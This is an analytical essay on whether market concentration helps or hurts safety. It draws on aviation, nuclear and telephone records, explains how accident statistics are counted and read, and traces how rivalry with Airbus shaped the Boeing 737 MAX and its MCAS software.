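# Safety records of concentrated industries, from aircraft manufacturing to nuclear reactor vendors

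## Concentrated industries and how their safety is measured

A concentrated industry is one where a few firms make most of the sales. It is called an oligopoly if it has a few sellers, a duopoly if it has two, and a monopoly if it has one. Such industries supply several technologies that can kill many people or that a country cannot do without. Two companies build almost all large airliners. A few firms design jet engines, and a few others design nuclear reactors. For most of the twentieth century, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) ran most of the telephone service in the United States.

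It is unclear whether having so few suppliers is good for safety. A regulator can watch two manufacturers more closely than two hundred, and two manufacturers can learn quickly from each other's accidents. But a country that buys from only two cannot easily punish either of them, and a single design fault can affect half the world's aircraft. The question has become more pressing now that a few companies develop the most capable AI models. Older industries have decades of records against which to check these arguments, but interpreting those records requires knowing which part of each industry is concentrated and what its safety figures count.

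### Which part is concentrated

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. It ranges from near 0 for a market of many small firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Two firms with half the market each score 50² + 50² = 5,000, and in general *n* equal firms score 10,000/*n*. Squaring gives big firms extra weight, so for a given number of firms, unequal shares raise the index. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of a market split 30, 30, 20 and 20, which scores 2,600, compared with 2,500 for four equal firms.

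Under their 2023 merger guidelines, American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The Trump administration decided to keep those guidelines, according to Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025). A market with five equal competitors, which many people would consider lively, scores 2,000 and therefore counts as highly concentrated.

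Airliner manufacturing is far above that threshold. In 2025 Airbus delivered 793 aircraft (Airbus, 2026) and Boeing delivered 600 (The National, 2026). If they were the only manufacturers, that 57 to 43 split would give an HHI of about 5,100. DW's *Boeing woes unlikely to disturb duopoly* (2019) put their combined share at 90% of the passenger planes built in the previous five years and 99% of orders for large ones. If they instead had 90% of the market, split in the same proportions, the HHI would be between 4,100 and 4,200. Snyder's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) uses Amazon to illustrate how much the index depends on how the market is defined. Amazon's chief executive told Congress in 2020 that the company had less than 1% of a market worth $25 trillion.

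Market shares also don't show how hard it is for airlines to switch manufacturers. At the end of 2025 Airbus had 8,754 unfilled orders, eleven years of production at that year's pace. It planned 870 deliveries for 2026 and needed to deliver a record 160 jets in December to reach that target, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026). An airline that loses confidence in Boeing cannot order from Airbus and expect planes the next year. New entrants have also struggled. The Canadian firm Bombardier sold half of its C-Series operation to Airbus after Boeing filed a trade complaint against it, and the Chinese state manufacturer Comac brought its C919 into service years late.

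Aircraft engine manufacturing is similarly concentrated. AirInsight's *Breaking Into Duopolies in Commercial Aviation* lists Rolls-Royce and General Electric (GE) as the makers of engines for wide-body aircraft, and Pratt & Whitney and CFM International for narrow-bodies. CFM is a joint venture of GE and France's Safran, so GE has a stake in both pairs. Buyers of some aircraft have no choice of engine maker. The Boeing 737 MAX comes only with CFM engines, and the Airbus A350 only with Rolls-Royce engines.

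Few companies design airliners, but many fly and maintain them. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, has more than 370 members carrying about 85% of world air traffic (IATA, 2026). If 370 airlines of equal size shared the whole market, its HHI would be 27. Real airlines vary greatly in size and some dominate their home airports, but the worldwide market is far from a duopoly.

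The main nuclear reactor vendors, the companies that design and sell reactors, are Rosatom in Russia, Westinghouse in the United States, Framatome in France, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the American–Japanese partnership GE Vernova Hitachi, and two Chinese state groups. Russian and Chinese vendors have supplied most of the reactors begun in the past ten years. Annual market shares mean little because only ten reactors may be started worldwide in a year. The vendors depend on a few steelworks with presses large enough to forge a reactor vessel, including Japan Steel Works, Framatome's forge at Le Creusot and Doosan in South Korea. The number of operators varies by country. Électricité de France runs every power reactor in France. In the United States, about twenty companies share some ninety-five reactors, and the largest, Constellation, runs roughly a fifth of them.

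American telephone service before 1984 was the most concentrated case. AT&T's Bell System had about four-fifths of the country's telephones, which by itself puts the national HHI above 6,400. Local concentration was even higher, because the independent companies that had the other fifth mostly worked in their own territories, so nearly every customer faced a monopoly. Today three companies, AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, provide most American mobile service.

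### Harm to people and loss of service

Each industry measures safety differently. The aviation industry counts fatal accidents per million flights. The nuclear industry counts core damage accidents, in which the fuel overheats and begins to melt or break up, per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Because core damage is so rare, operators also track unplanned shutdowns, usually per 7,000 hours of running, or roughly a year of normal operation. Telephone engineers count minutes of downtime. An exchange that works 99.999% of the time is down for 5.3 minutes a year.

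Some of these measures track harm to people and others track lost service, and the two can move in opposite directions. Grounding an aircraft type, for example, worsens the service figures but can prevent deaths. Aviation regulators can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying a type of aircraft or engine. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, regulators around the world grounded the type. American Airlines had to cancel about 140 flights a day and Southwest about 200, as Fortune (2019) reported. Deaths in air accidents fell from 559 in 2018 to 293 in 2019, and Jan-Arwed Richter of the German accident-tracking firm JACDEC credited the grounding, telling DW that another MAX crash would "in all probability" have followed had the aircraft stayed in service. One year's drop in deaths is weak evidence for that, for reasons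 discussed below, but the logic is sound.

An unplanned reactor shutdown is ambiguous in the same way, because it means that something went wrong but also that the protection system worked. A falling number of shutdowns may come from better maintenance, or from operators who have grown reluctant to shut the reactor down. Telephone exchanges differ from aircraft and reactors because they have no safe resting state. An aircraft on the ground harms nobody, but when an exchange fails, people cannot call an ambulance, so the loss of service is itself the main danger.

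### Four counts of the same year

Even "fatal accidents per million flights" is less simple than it sounds. IATA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, the United Nations agency for aviation), Airbus and Boeing each published global figures for 2025. The manufacturers' figures are in Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) and Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026).

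| Source | Aircraft covered | Flights (millions) | Fatal accidents | Per million flights | Counts Air India 171? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IATA | Commercial jets and turboprops of at least 5.7 tonnes | 38.7 | 8 | 0.21 | Yes |
| ICAO | Scheduled airline flights, aircraft above 5.7 tonnes | 38 | 4 | 0.11 | Yes |
| Airbus | Jets with more than 40 seats | 35.2 | 3 | 0.09 | No |
| Boeing | Jets above 27.2 tonnes, except Russian- and Chinese-built ones | 33.1 | 3 | 0.09 | No |

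The highest rate is more than twice the lowest. Half of the eight fatal accidents IATA counted involved turboprops, which the manufacturers leave out. The last column is more surprising because both manufacturers exclude Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people. It was by far the worst accident of the year, but investigators have not yet classified its cause. The rule is public, and Boeing adds such accidents once they are classified, though it only recently added the EgyptAir crash of 2016. For now, Boeing's tally by aircraft type shows no 787 ever destroyed in an accident.

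A fifth count differs even more. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) has an average of 11.8 fatal airliner accidents a year for 2020–24, about double IATA's average of six for 2021–25. None of these organisations is wrong, but a rate from one isn't comparable with a rate from another.

### Why rare accidents are hard to read

According to ICAO, fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, which it called "a significant achievement". But if the risk had stayed the same and traffic had been equal in both years, chance alone would split fourteen accidents at least this unevenly about 18% of the time. Deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash accounted for most of the 2025 total. Airbus relies on ten-year averages for this reason.

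The difficulty is worse for a single aircraft type. At a background rate of 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights, close to IATA's five-year figure of one in 5.6 million, a new type that has made 500,000 flights should have had 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 accidents. If accidents happen independently, their number follows the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* accidents when the expected number is λ is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. With λ = 0.1, the chance of no accidents is 90.5%, the chance of one is 9%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.5%. A fair number of good designs will therefore have one early crash through bad luck, but a second is cause for alarm.

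The MAX had its two crashes within about 650,000 flights, according to KING 5, a Seattle television station. At the background rate, the expected number was 0.13, and the chance of two or more was about 0.8%. That is strong evidence against the aircraft, though a little weaker than it looks, because people run this calculation only after crashes have happened. Boeing's tables list more than thirty jet types. If each had made its first 650,000 flights at the same background risk, the chance that at least one would have two or more crashes by luck would be roughly one in five. Physical evidence that the same piece of flight-control software had activated in both MAX crashes settled the matter.

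A clean record is even harder to interpret. If each flight has probability *p* of a fatal accident, the chance of *N* flights without one is (1 − *p*)^*N*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on drug trials, gives the *p* at which this chance falls to 5% as 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*). For large *N*, that is very nearly 3/*N*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Any higher risk would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* notes that seeing no harm in a trial does not show that the drug is harmless.

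By this rule, an aircraft type with a million flights and no fatal accident could still, at 95% confidence, have a true rate as high as 3 per million, fifteen times the world average. Showing that a type is no worse than average takes 15 million flights without a fatal accident, which is about five months of flying for the world's entire jet fleet. Fifty identical reactors that run for forty years without core damage add up to 2,000 reactor-years, so their true rate of core damage could still be as high as 1.5 per thousand reactor-years. Regulators commonly want less than one in ten thousand. No fleet of one design will ever run long enough to demonstrate that, so the claim has to rest on engineering analysis.

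These calculations assume that accidents are independent, which is doubtful in a concentrated industry. The more alike the machines are, the fewer independent trials a long record contains, because several supposedly independent units can fail for one shared reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Leaving aside partial melts at some smaller and older plants, five reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of nuclear power worldwide, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. But three of the five were at Fukushima, where one tsunami knocked out the cooling of all three. Counting accidents instead of reactors gives a rate of about one per 6,700 reactor-years.

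### The problem of comparison

Even if the rates were perfectly accurate, it would be hard to tell how concentration had affected them. There are only a few concentrated industries, they differ in nearly every respect, and nobody can run a trial comparing the safety of airliners in a market with two manufacturers and a market with ten.

Accident rates fell as the number of aircraft manufacturers fell, but this does not show that concentration made flying safer, because regulation and technology changed over the same decades. In the 1960s, an American airline could buy jets from Boeing, Douglas, Lockheed or Convair. As that list shrank to one American manufacturer, certification (a regulator's finding that a design, or a single aircraft built to it, meets the safety rules) became steadily more demanding. Engines, cockpit instruments and pilot training also improved.

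Comparisons are more useful when they hold one factor constant. Boeing's figures show that the fatal accident rate for jets fell by 60% between 2006–15 and 2016–25. The same two firms dominated the market in both decades, so a change in the number of makers cannot explain the fall. Comparing regions varies the operators instead, since airlines around the world fly jets that come largely from the same factories. By IATA's count, the jets of African airlines had 5.37 accidents of all kinds per million flights over 2021–25, nearly forty times the rate of 0.14 for North Asian airlines. These rates rest on very few accidents, about three a year for the African airlines and one for the North Asian, and the African fleet is older. Even so, a gap that wide must come mostly from how airlines fly and maintain their aircraft, and from who supervises them.

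## Why flying became safe: concentration, regulation and shared learning

If having fewer manufacturers made flying safer, safety should have improved at roughly the same times as the number of manufacturers fell. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated passengers' risk of death per boarding in a 2024 paper, which MIT News summarises in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The table compares their figures with the number of Western companies making wide-body jets, the twin-aisle aircraft used mostly on long routes.

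| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Times safer than the period before | Wide-body makers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | – | 4 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 | 2 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 | 2 |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 | 2 |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 | 2 |

The timing of safety gains fits badly with the consolidation of aircraft manufacturers. Lockheed stopped making airliners in 1984 and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, which left Boeing and Airbus. The number of manufacturers has not changed since, yet the biggest improvement in safety came in 2008–17. Flying also became much safer while there were still more manufacturers. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, found that the death risk per flight on the big established US domestic airlines fell tenfold between the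 early 1960s and 1977–86.

The jet fleet was never spread evenly among many makers. According to Boeing, its aircraft have made 62% of all jet departures since 1959, but it built only 46% of the jets now in service. The leader's share fell even as the number of makers did. The fleet may become concentrated long after manufacturing does, because aircraft fly for decades. The cargo jet that crashed in Louisville in November 2025, killing 14 people, was a 34-year-old McDonnell Douglas MD-11.

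Accident rates also fell about tenfold within a single manufacturer's range, Boeing's 737. The first 737s, from the late 1960s, have had 0.87 fatal hull losses (accidents that destroyed the aircraft and killed someone) per million departures. The rate is 0.27 for the 1980s versions and 0.08 for the generation that followed in the late 1990s. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better aircraft, because the newer jets have flown only in safer decades.

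Barnett suggests that collision-avoidance equipment, training and the work of regulators and investigators all helped make flying safer. According to an MIT News report on an earlier edition of the study, he has also said that his numbers show the trend but not its causes.

### The same aircraft under different regulators

Boeing's regional figures are closer to a test, because they cover three decades of flying by airlines with much the same suppliers. The table gives hull losses (aircraft damaged beyond economic repair) and fatal accidents per million departures.

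| Airlines based in | Hull losses, 1996–2005 | Hull losses, 2006–15 | Hull losses, 2016–25 | Fatal accidents, 2016–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North and Central America | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Asia and Pacific | 1.23 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Middle East | 5.83 | 1.73 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| South America | 3.17 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Western and Central Africa | 48.38 | 25.20 | 11.63 | 0 |

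Asian and Pacific airlines had more than twice North America's hull-loss rate in 1996–2005 and now match it. Middle Eastern airlines cut theirs by a factor of fifteen. Most of the improvement must have come from newer fleets, better airlines, better airports and stricter supervision.

The African figure needs care because it rests on six hull losses in roughly half a million departures, none of them fatal. An airline may also scrap an old jet after damage that would be worth repairing on a new one, which is why IATA dropped hull losses from its headline rates in 2025. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) puts the fatality risk on African airlines' jets at zero for 2021–25. Their turboprops had a risk of 4.12 per million flights, with each crash weighted by the share of people aboard who died. The main turboprop market is also highly concentrated, with the Franco-Italian company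 ATR well ahead of its rivals. Yet turboprops worldwide have nearly four times the accident rate of jets, though they also use shorter runways and worse-equipped airports.

Some of the regional gap may come from differences in runways, weather and air traffic control rather than from the airlines themselves. In slides covering 2000–05, Barnett (2006) put the death risk per jet flight at 1 in 13 million on rich countries' airlines and 1 in 1.5 million on developing countries' airlines. On routes between the two groups of countries, where their airlines compete directly and share the same conditions, both had a risk of 1 in 1.5 million. Barnett (2019) found that over 2000–15 the risk on such routes was slightly higher on rich countries' airlines, at 1 in 2 million, than on developing countries' airlines, at 1 in 2.5 million.

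One weakness of that result is that only some airlines from poorer countries fly to London or New York. They are usually the larger and better-equipped ones, and American and European authorities can bar airlines whose home regulators fall short. Airlines can therefore have equal safety records on shared routes even if regulation at home is weak, provided that a stronger regulator inspects them abroad.

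Direct measures of supervision support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear. ICAO audits national authorities, and their average score in 2025 was 69%. The weakest areas included correcting known safety problems and keeping enough qualified staff. Airlines on IATA's register of audited operators had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for the rest, but unaudited airlines fly mostly turboprops. Among jets, IATA members had 0.78 accidents per million flights over 2021–25, only a little below the world rate of 0.98. The difference was much wider among turboprops, where IATA members had a rate of 1.16 against 3.70 worldwide. Better airlines may be more likely to join, so even this gap cannot be credited entirely to the audits.

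### When American airlines began to compete

Until 1978 the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress then ended those controls, and new airlines quickly entered the market. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the separate agency that regulates aviation safety, kept its powers. Deregulation was therefore a test of what happens when competition rises sharply while safety law stays in force.

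Many people expected airlines to cut corners after deregulation. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, found that total accidents per million flights fell by 54% between the ten years before deregulation and the ten years after, close to what the 1955–77 trend predicted. Neglected maintenance would probably have raised the share of accidents that began with equipment failure, but these accidents fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, more than accidents as a whole. A study of 42 engines at seven airlines found that the airlines sent them to the workshop less often after 1978, but that the engines were no more likely to shut down.

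The best evidence that deregulation slowed safety gains comes from new airlines. Barnett and Higgins put passengers' death risk in 1979–86 at 1 in 870,000 per flight on the 19 new jet airlines and 1 in 11.8 million on the established ones. They concluded that flying would probably have become safer still without deregulation. But only three of the 19 new airlines had a fatal accident, and each had just one. Studies of all accidents, which are far more common than fatal ones, found the new airlines no worse than the established ones, and one study put their accident rate at less than half that of the established airlines. The average death risk per flight across old and new airlines still fell, from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

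Cheaper fares probably saved lives on the roads too. By one estimate, deregulation prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year because people flew instead of driving. Rose found that implausibly high, but calculated that even a fifth of the effect would save more than 300 lives a year, which exceeds the number of passengers killed on U.S. airlines in any of the previous ten years.

The industry later consolidated again. Mergers halved the number of US airlines between 2001 and 2024, according to *Reshaping Competition Policy for the US Airline Industry* (Moss, 2025). Four airlines carried 76% of domestic passengers in the first half of 2024, though ITIF's *Comments to the Departments of Justice and Transportation Regarding Competition* (2025) argues that competition on individual routes has grown. American flying became safer both while the number of airlines was growing and while airlines were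 merging, so it is hard to find an effect of concentration on safety in either direction.

### Profits and accidents

A smaller effect could still hide inside that trend. Competition can reduce profits, and an airline short of money might delay maintenance or hire less experienced pilots. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. For each airline and year, she modelled the expected number of accidents as

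expected accidents = departures × e^(*a* + *b* × last year's operating margin + other factors).

The other factors included average flight length, experience, the share of international flights, flying in Alaska and the year. Operating margin is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. Rose used the previous year's margin because a crash costs money, so low profits in the same year might result from an accident rather than cause it.

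Rose estimated *b* at −0.97. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, one standard deviation in her data, was associated with about 7% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate alone is only moderately convincing, since chance would produce one that far from zero about one time in fourteen if profits made no difference. The estimate became larger and more precise when she compared each airline only with its own average. That comparison removes the effect of an airline's lasting qualities, so the result counts against the idea that good managers simply deliver both profits and safety.

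The link between profits and safety seemed strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample and close to zero among the largest. There were too few accidents to establish this difference, so Rose turned to incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident and were almost thirty times as common. Each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4–8% fewer reported incidents among small airlines, but higher profits went with more reported incidents among the largest. Incident counts depend on honest reporting, but if struggling airlines hide their incidents, the true link among small airlines would be stronger than Rose measured. She suggested that the largest airlines may differ because the FAA watches them more closely or because they can borrow more easily in bad years.

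In a later study of 133 US airlines over 1990–2007, Peter Madsen found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News. This does not support the view that richer airlines are safer. The pattern may arise because managers cut safety spending when a small saving would let them hit a profit target.

Even on Rose's figures, a 7.6-point drop in every airline's margin after 1978 would have raised accidents by only about 7%, whereas accidents actually fell by more than half over the same years. Her result is more useful for deciding where to focus inspections than for arguing that airlines' profits should be protected.

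Even when there were more manufacturers to choose from, the market did not consistently punish McDonnell Douglas for crashes. When an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 in Chicago in May 1979 and 273 people died, the company lost about 10% of its market value in four days. It lost roughly another 10% when the FAA grounded the type. Rose thought that investors may have been responding more to the FAA than to any loss of reputation. The shares hardly reacted when another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, although early reports blamed the design of its hydraulics. A third of passengers booking in the first two weeks after that crash avoided the DC-10, but within eight weeks bookings were almost back to normal.

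### How one airline's accident becomes everyone's lesson

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread a similar clearance at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but nobody else, even though the industry was concentrated and heavily protected from competition. A dozen or so large airlines dominated it, the government set their fares, and no new company had joined their ranks since 1938.

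Four arrangements now carry such warnings, and each relies on some protection from blame.

**Accident investigation.** Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, makes the country where an accident happens responsible for investigating it. The countries that registered, operate, designed and built the aircraft may all send representatives. The investigation must be independent, and its purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators must produce a preliminary report within thirty days and should finish within a year if possible. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of reports on accidents in 2019–23 as the convention requires, with regional rates ranging from 19% in Africa to 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics. CIS airlines nevertheless have an accident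 rate well above the world average, so completing reports is not enough by itself to make flying safe.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects confidential reports of mistakes that did no harm and so would not prompt an investigation. The FAA tried to run such a scheme itself in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took it over in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their accounts to NASA, where analysts remove the names. NASA then passes warnings to the industry and puts the anonymous reports in a public database. In return, the FAA waives fines and suspensions for people who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or people who have broken the rules in the past five years.

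Staff reports cover only what people notice, but airliners also record hundreds of measurements continuously. Since 2007, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has combined these recordings from dozens of airlines with staff reports and radar tracks. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landing approaches, for example, with the average for all airlines, but it cannot look up a named competitor. FAA rules and the programme's agreements restrict the use of the data for punishment, except in cases such as crimes or deliberate violations. Without these limits, an airline that contributed honestly would give evidence to its regulator and its rivals.

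Collecting safety data does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. American investigators then reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner had come within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases the gap was less than 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA already had this information but had not moved the helicopter route.

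The US government and the aviation industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) after two crashes in 1996, of a ValuJet and a TWA aircraft, killed 340 people. Its members include the FAA, NASA, airlines, pilots' unions, Boeing, Airbus and engine makers. The team first chooses a type of accident that kills many people, and its analysts list everything that went wrong in past cases. They then score each possible remedy by how much risk it would remove and how practical it is. Members choose the best remedies by consensus, each organisation carries out its share, and the team checks the data to see whether the hazard has declined. According to Boeing, CAST assigns every fatal accident to one principal category so that it can track each kind of risk over time.

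One of the first problems the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) studied was crews flying working aircraft into the ground. Older warning systems measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below it, so they gave little warning of a mountain ahead. Newer ones compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. CAST backed the new system, and the FAA made it compulsory on American airliners by 2005. Only one of the 31 fatal accidents that Boeing counts worldwide in 2016–25 involved a working aircraft flown into the ground.

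### The 83% fall

CAST aimed to cut the fatal accident rate in American commercial aviation by 80% in ten years. The FAA later announced that the fatality risk had fallen by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It gave part of the credit to new aircraft and regulations, though people often cite the figure as the team's achievement.

Some of the fall would have happened anyway. Barnett finds that the risk of dying on a flight drops by about 7% a year worldwide, which cuts it by about half over ten years (0.93¹⁰ = 0.48). An 83% fall leaves 17% of the original risk, so nearly a threefold reduction remains to be explained. American airlines also retired many older jets after the attacks of September 2001, and from 1997 the FAA held most commuter airlines to the same rules as large ones. Chance matters too, because governments start safety programmes after terrible years, which tend to be followed by better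 ones whatever anyone does. The period also ended just before a commuter aircraft crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people.

Boeing's figures do not show that North America improved faster than regions that started teams like CAST later or not at all, as would be expected if CAST made a large difference of its own. Between 1996–2005 and 2016–25, the fatal accident rate of jets fell by 70% in North and Central America, 73% in Europe and 88% in Asia and the Pacific. The comparison is rough, because the first decade already includes most of CAST's early work and the North American region is wider than the United States. It may also understate CAST's effect, since Boeing and Airbus sell the same terrain warning systems to airlines everywhere. Remedies agreed in Washington would then reduce accidents in other regions too, so CAST could have worked without creating a gap between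 regions.

CAST probably sped up the adoption of some good remedies, most clearly terrain warning, but nobody can say how much of the 83% is due to CAST.

### What having two manufacturers adds

The best argument that having few manufacturers makes flying safer is that remedies spread widely. When Boeing or Airbus changes a cockpit warning, a manual or a maintenance schedule, the change can reach hundreds of airlines, including those whose own regulators would not have thought of it. The American and European authorities oversee nearly all large airliner designs, and other countries generally adopt their airworthiness directives. Annex 13 has a similar effect because it allows the country of manufacture to join an investigation. American and French investigators therefore attend most serious accidents involving large jets and build up experience that no single airline or small country could.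 With ten manufacturers in ten countries, this process would be slower and more prone to error.

But manufacturers are only one of the groups that share safety information, and the other groups have many members. ASRS depends on hundreds of thousands of individual pilots, controllers and mechanics, and ASIAS on dozens of airlines that compete on fares. They contribute because the law and the agreements limit how the information can be used against them, and they would need that protection however many airlines there were. The TWA crash of 1974 shows that a small industry with little price competition still failed to share what it knew when it lacked that protection.

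These systems also rely mainly on information from flights, so they show a design fault after it has begun to cause trouble. They don't show what the manufacturer's engineers knew before the aircraft entered service, which is where the 737 MAX case begins.

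## How rivalry with Airbus shaped the Boeing 737 MAX

At the start of 2011, Boeing had been studying an all-new successor to the 737 since 2005 and had no plan to build the 737 MAX. By the end of August, it had set the successor aside and announced that it would put new engines on the existing aircraft instead.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the most detailed account of this decision and its consequences. The committee collected about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen formal interviews. Its Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, so the harshest judgements reflect one party's view, but most of the evidence about what Boeing knew comes from the company's own emails and design documents. Indonesian investigators and the US National Transportation Safety Board reached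 similar conclusions about the main technical faults.

### Why Boeing kept the old aircraft

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle A320 with new engines that were expected to be up to 15% more fuel-efficient. A month later James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, played down the threat at a staff meeting. He said that Airbus would find the job harder than it thought, that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737, and that Boeing would probably bring out a new small airliner towards the end of the decade.

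That spring Gerard Arpey, the chief executive of American Airlines, called Jim McNerney, his counterpart at Boeing. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. According to the New York Times, the committee's source for this episode, Arpey said that American was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus and that Boeing would have to offer something similar soon to keep American's business. In July American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, half of them A320neos, and pledged to buy 200 from Boeing, including 100 re-engined 737s that Boeing had not yet formally decided to make. Boeing launched the new aircraft on 30 August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 of them.

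Re-engining the 737 was much cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst, estimated in 2011 that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion. The true gap may have been wider. *Economics of a Tragedy*, by the economist Roger Morefield, puts the cost of a new airliner at more than $30 billion and the development time at ten years or more. Boeing had spent an estimated $32 billion on its previous new airliner, the 787, by the time it entered service in 2011.

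American's order shows why Boeing felt it had to move fast. The credit-rating agency Moody's later estimated Boeing made $12–15 million on each MAX. At that rate, Boeing would have made $3.1–3.9 billion on the 260 aircraft American bought from Airbus, about what Aboulafia expected the whole re-engining to cost.

Re-engining the 737 was not reckless in itself. Boeing had already done it twice, and designing an aircraft from scratch carries its own risks. Regulators grounded the newly designed 787 worldwide in January 2013 because its new batteries had caught fire, and the NTSB found that Boeing had made flawed assumptions in that aircraft's safety assessment too. The 737's new engines created an aerodynamic problem, but Boeing could have solved it better.

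### The promise of no simulator training

An airline with hundreds of 737s wants its pilots to move between the old and new versions with as little retraining as possible. The FAA sets five levels of training for this. Level A may involve only reading a bulletin. Level B adds lectures or computer lessons and a test, and Level E requires time in a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing made it a design objective that pilots moving to the MAX would need no more than Level B training, lasting at most 16 hours.

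In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer for the MAX, and agreed to cut at least $1 million from the price of every aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. By 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and $391 million. Morefield reports that such jets sell for roughly half of their list price of $110–120 million. The discount was therefore about 2% of what Southwest paid for each aircraft, but 7–8% of Boeing's estimated profit on it.

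This commitment affected the design. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, a computed speed that can be compared with the measured one, as Boeing had done on the 787. Managers refused because of the cost and the chance that the change would lead to simulator training. Later that year the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, listed the new flight-control software among the things that could push training above Level B.

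Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course. The FAA did not provisionally agree until August 2016, when it estimated that pilots could finish the computer lessons in about two hours. Boeing's chief technical pilot, whose team handled training, wrote in March 2017 that the company would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require a simulator. A few months later he talked an airline out of using one.

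### How MCAS worked

The 737 sits low because Boeing designed it in the 1960s, when many passengers boarded by stairs and ground crews often loaded luggage by hand. The engines on the previous generation hung only 17 inches above the ground, compared with at least 28 inches on the 787. To fit the MAX's larger engines, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, and lengthened the nose gear by about eight inches.

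The engines' new position changed how the MAX flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Adding thrust at a high angle pitched the nose up further. The rules also require the force on the control column to change smoothly, but the column slackened in a steep, fast turn that manufacturers must test. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem well enough, and then turned to software.

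The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor on the fuselage showed too high an angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

The first version of MCAS acted only at high speed, in manoeuvres that an airline flight would hardly ever involve, and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. But test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing allowed MCAS to act at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It did not redo its analysis of what would happen if the system malfunctioned.

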